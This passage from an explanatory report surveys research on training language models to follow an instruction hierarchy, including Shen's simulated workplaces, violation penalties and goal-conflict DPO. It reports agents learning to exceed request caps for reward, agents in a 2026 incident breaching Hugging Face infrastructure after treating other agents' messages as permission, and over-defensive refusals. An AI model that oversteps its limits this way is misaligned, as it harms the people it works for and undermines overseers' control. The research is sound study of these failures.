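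The most likely cause, as with IF-RLVR, is that the grader doesn't reward good writing on conflict tasks. The loss is far smaller than the one Pyatkin and colleagues found on AlpacaEval, perhaps because OpenAI mixed in writing tasks.

Users may also dislike a model that puts someone else's instructions first. In an example from OpenAI, a developer tells a maths tutor not to reveal answers, and a student begs for one. A student rating that conversation might well prefer a tutor that gave the answer. But this explains the chat scores only if the rated conversations contained conflicting instructions, and most ordinary conversations don't. Training a second copy of the model on only the ordinary tasks would show how much of the drop in scores the conflict tasks caused.

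*HIPO* (2026) instead keeps the user's wishes in the reward. One judge score measures compliance with the system prompt and another measures usefulness to the user. Training maximises usefulness while treating compliance as a constraint, and adjusts the weight on compliance as it goes. The usefulness score could distinguish a good three-sentence explanation from a refusal, which the IH-Challenge grader can't do on a conflict task. But the guarantee of compliance depends on how accurately the judge measures it.

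### When the work itself rewards crossing a limit

An agent that uses tools can face a conflict even when all the messages it receives agree, because crossing a limit in its instructions can raise its reward for the task. Shen (2026) built simulated workplaces to study this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In one, an agent completes computing jobs on its own machine and by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions cap the number of requests, but the tools keep working past the cap, and extra requests produce more genuine work.

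Shen admitted a task only after verifying that an agent could complete it within the limits, and that some run that broke them would earn more than any run that didn't. The experiments compared training on the task reward alone with training on

reward = R − λ · v

where R is the task reward, v is 1 if the agent broke a limit at any point in the run and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. Code reads v from the record of the agent's actions, so an agent can't erase a violation by tidying up afterwards.

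The penalty makes obedience the best strategy only if λ is larger than the gain from cheating. If the best honest run earns 0.7 and the best dishonest run earns 1, λ must be more than 0.3. In a GRPO group with three of those honest runs and one of the dishonest runs, the dishonest run has an advantage of 1.73 without the penalty. With λ at 1, its reward falls to 0 and its advantage to −1.73.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B both ways and tested each version 48 times with the cap in force and 48 times with a higher allowance.

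| | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task within the cap | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke the cap at some point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the cap (0–1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with the higher allowance (0–1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent better at its job but much worse at staying within the cap, which a developer who measured only the work would have missed. Under the cap, the agent trained with the penalty did much less work than the task-trained agent, but much of that difference came from requests the task-trained agent had no permission to make. With the higher allowance, the agent trained with the penalty used the extra requests and did nearly as much work as the task-trained agent, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the outside service.

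Unlike the IH-Challenge grader, the penalty leaves the task reward in place, so an agent that does nothing follows every rule but earns little reward. This requires a good measure of how well the task was done, which is easier to get for computing jobs than for an explanation of the sky.

Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, the agent eventually made profitable violations in 97.9% of its restricted attempts. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to cheat helped only partly. The benefit of training with the penalty did extend to unfamiliar tasks in which the rules for approving a release changed partway through. The safe completion rate on those tasks was 89.1%, compared with 53.1% after training on the task reward alone.

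These results come from one small model in environments designed so that code could detect every violation and an honest route always existed. Shen prefers such checks to a judge because a reviewer can see which action broke which requirement. Many real limits, such as "don't bother the client", would be hard to check with code. The underlying problem also occurs outside simulations. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model goes beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the increase could have other causes.

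### Two tasks in competition

The rules in IH-Challenge mostly restrict how a model responds. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point out that neither IH-Challenge nor a similar dataset from Nvidia includes conflicts between two complete tasks. They built 9,544 examples from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should put the user's sentence inside the tags rather than follow it.

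Code can carry out both of the conflicting instructions, so it produces both the right response and the wrong one. The researchers used these pairs for DPO. They measured conflict resistance, a model's performance with a conflict divided by its performance without one. Across four benchmarks unlike the training data, conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. In a few cases, the trained models did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers regard this as over-defence and a reason to add examples without conflicts.

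The result qualifies the advice to keep tasks easy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B got only 19.8% of these examples exactly right. When a failed response matched neither instruction's output, the model had usually chosen the right task but made a mistake carrying it out. Training helped anyway, probably because DPO supplies the correct response, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to generate it.

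Chen and colleagues connect their work to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system message.

### Who is at the top

Four levels may be too few for agents that also receive messages from other agents and instructions in files. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each instruction a privilege number, with no fixed limit on the number of levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) trains a model on five levels and discourages violations more strongly when they override a more privileged source. After training, the model resolved 83.8% of conflicts correctly,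 up from 24.5%.

Adding levels to the hierarchy settles more conflicts, but it doesn't make the highest instruction a good one. In the formula, B₁ equals C₁ as long as some response can satisfy the first source, and no later step can restore a response that the first source ruled out. Suppose a shopping assistant's system message prohibits any mention of a recall, and a parent asks whether a car seat is safe. A grader for that rule would reward any answer that hides the recall, and a model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly would give one. Bolliger and Jäger warn that the method that protects a safety policy can also put a company's interests above its users' wellbeing, for example by keeping a model from acknowledging product flaws.

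OpenAI limits what most instructions can do. Its Model Spec contains hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, including rules against helping to cause catastrophic or direct physical harm. OpenAI wants the model to obey developers and users except where an instruction falls into a category that requires refusal or a safe completion. A developer's order to hide a dangerous defect might violate one of these rules, depending on how the model interprets them. A grader that checks only compliance with the developer's message wouldn't teach the model to apply the rules.

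Someone also writes the hard rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator thezvi notes that the rules were previously outside the chain of command, but the revised version places them inside it, so whoever controls the platform level can change the other rules.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects the alternative of letting a model decide for itself which instructions to obey. It argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. It says benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. But a fixed chain of command also gives OpenAI a great deal of power, since it writes the rules that nobody below it can override.

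OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise binds the people who write the messages, but a model trained only to put the system message first would obey a message that broke the promise as reliably as any other.
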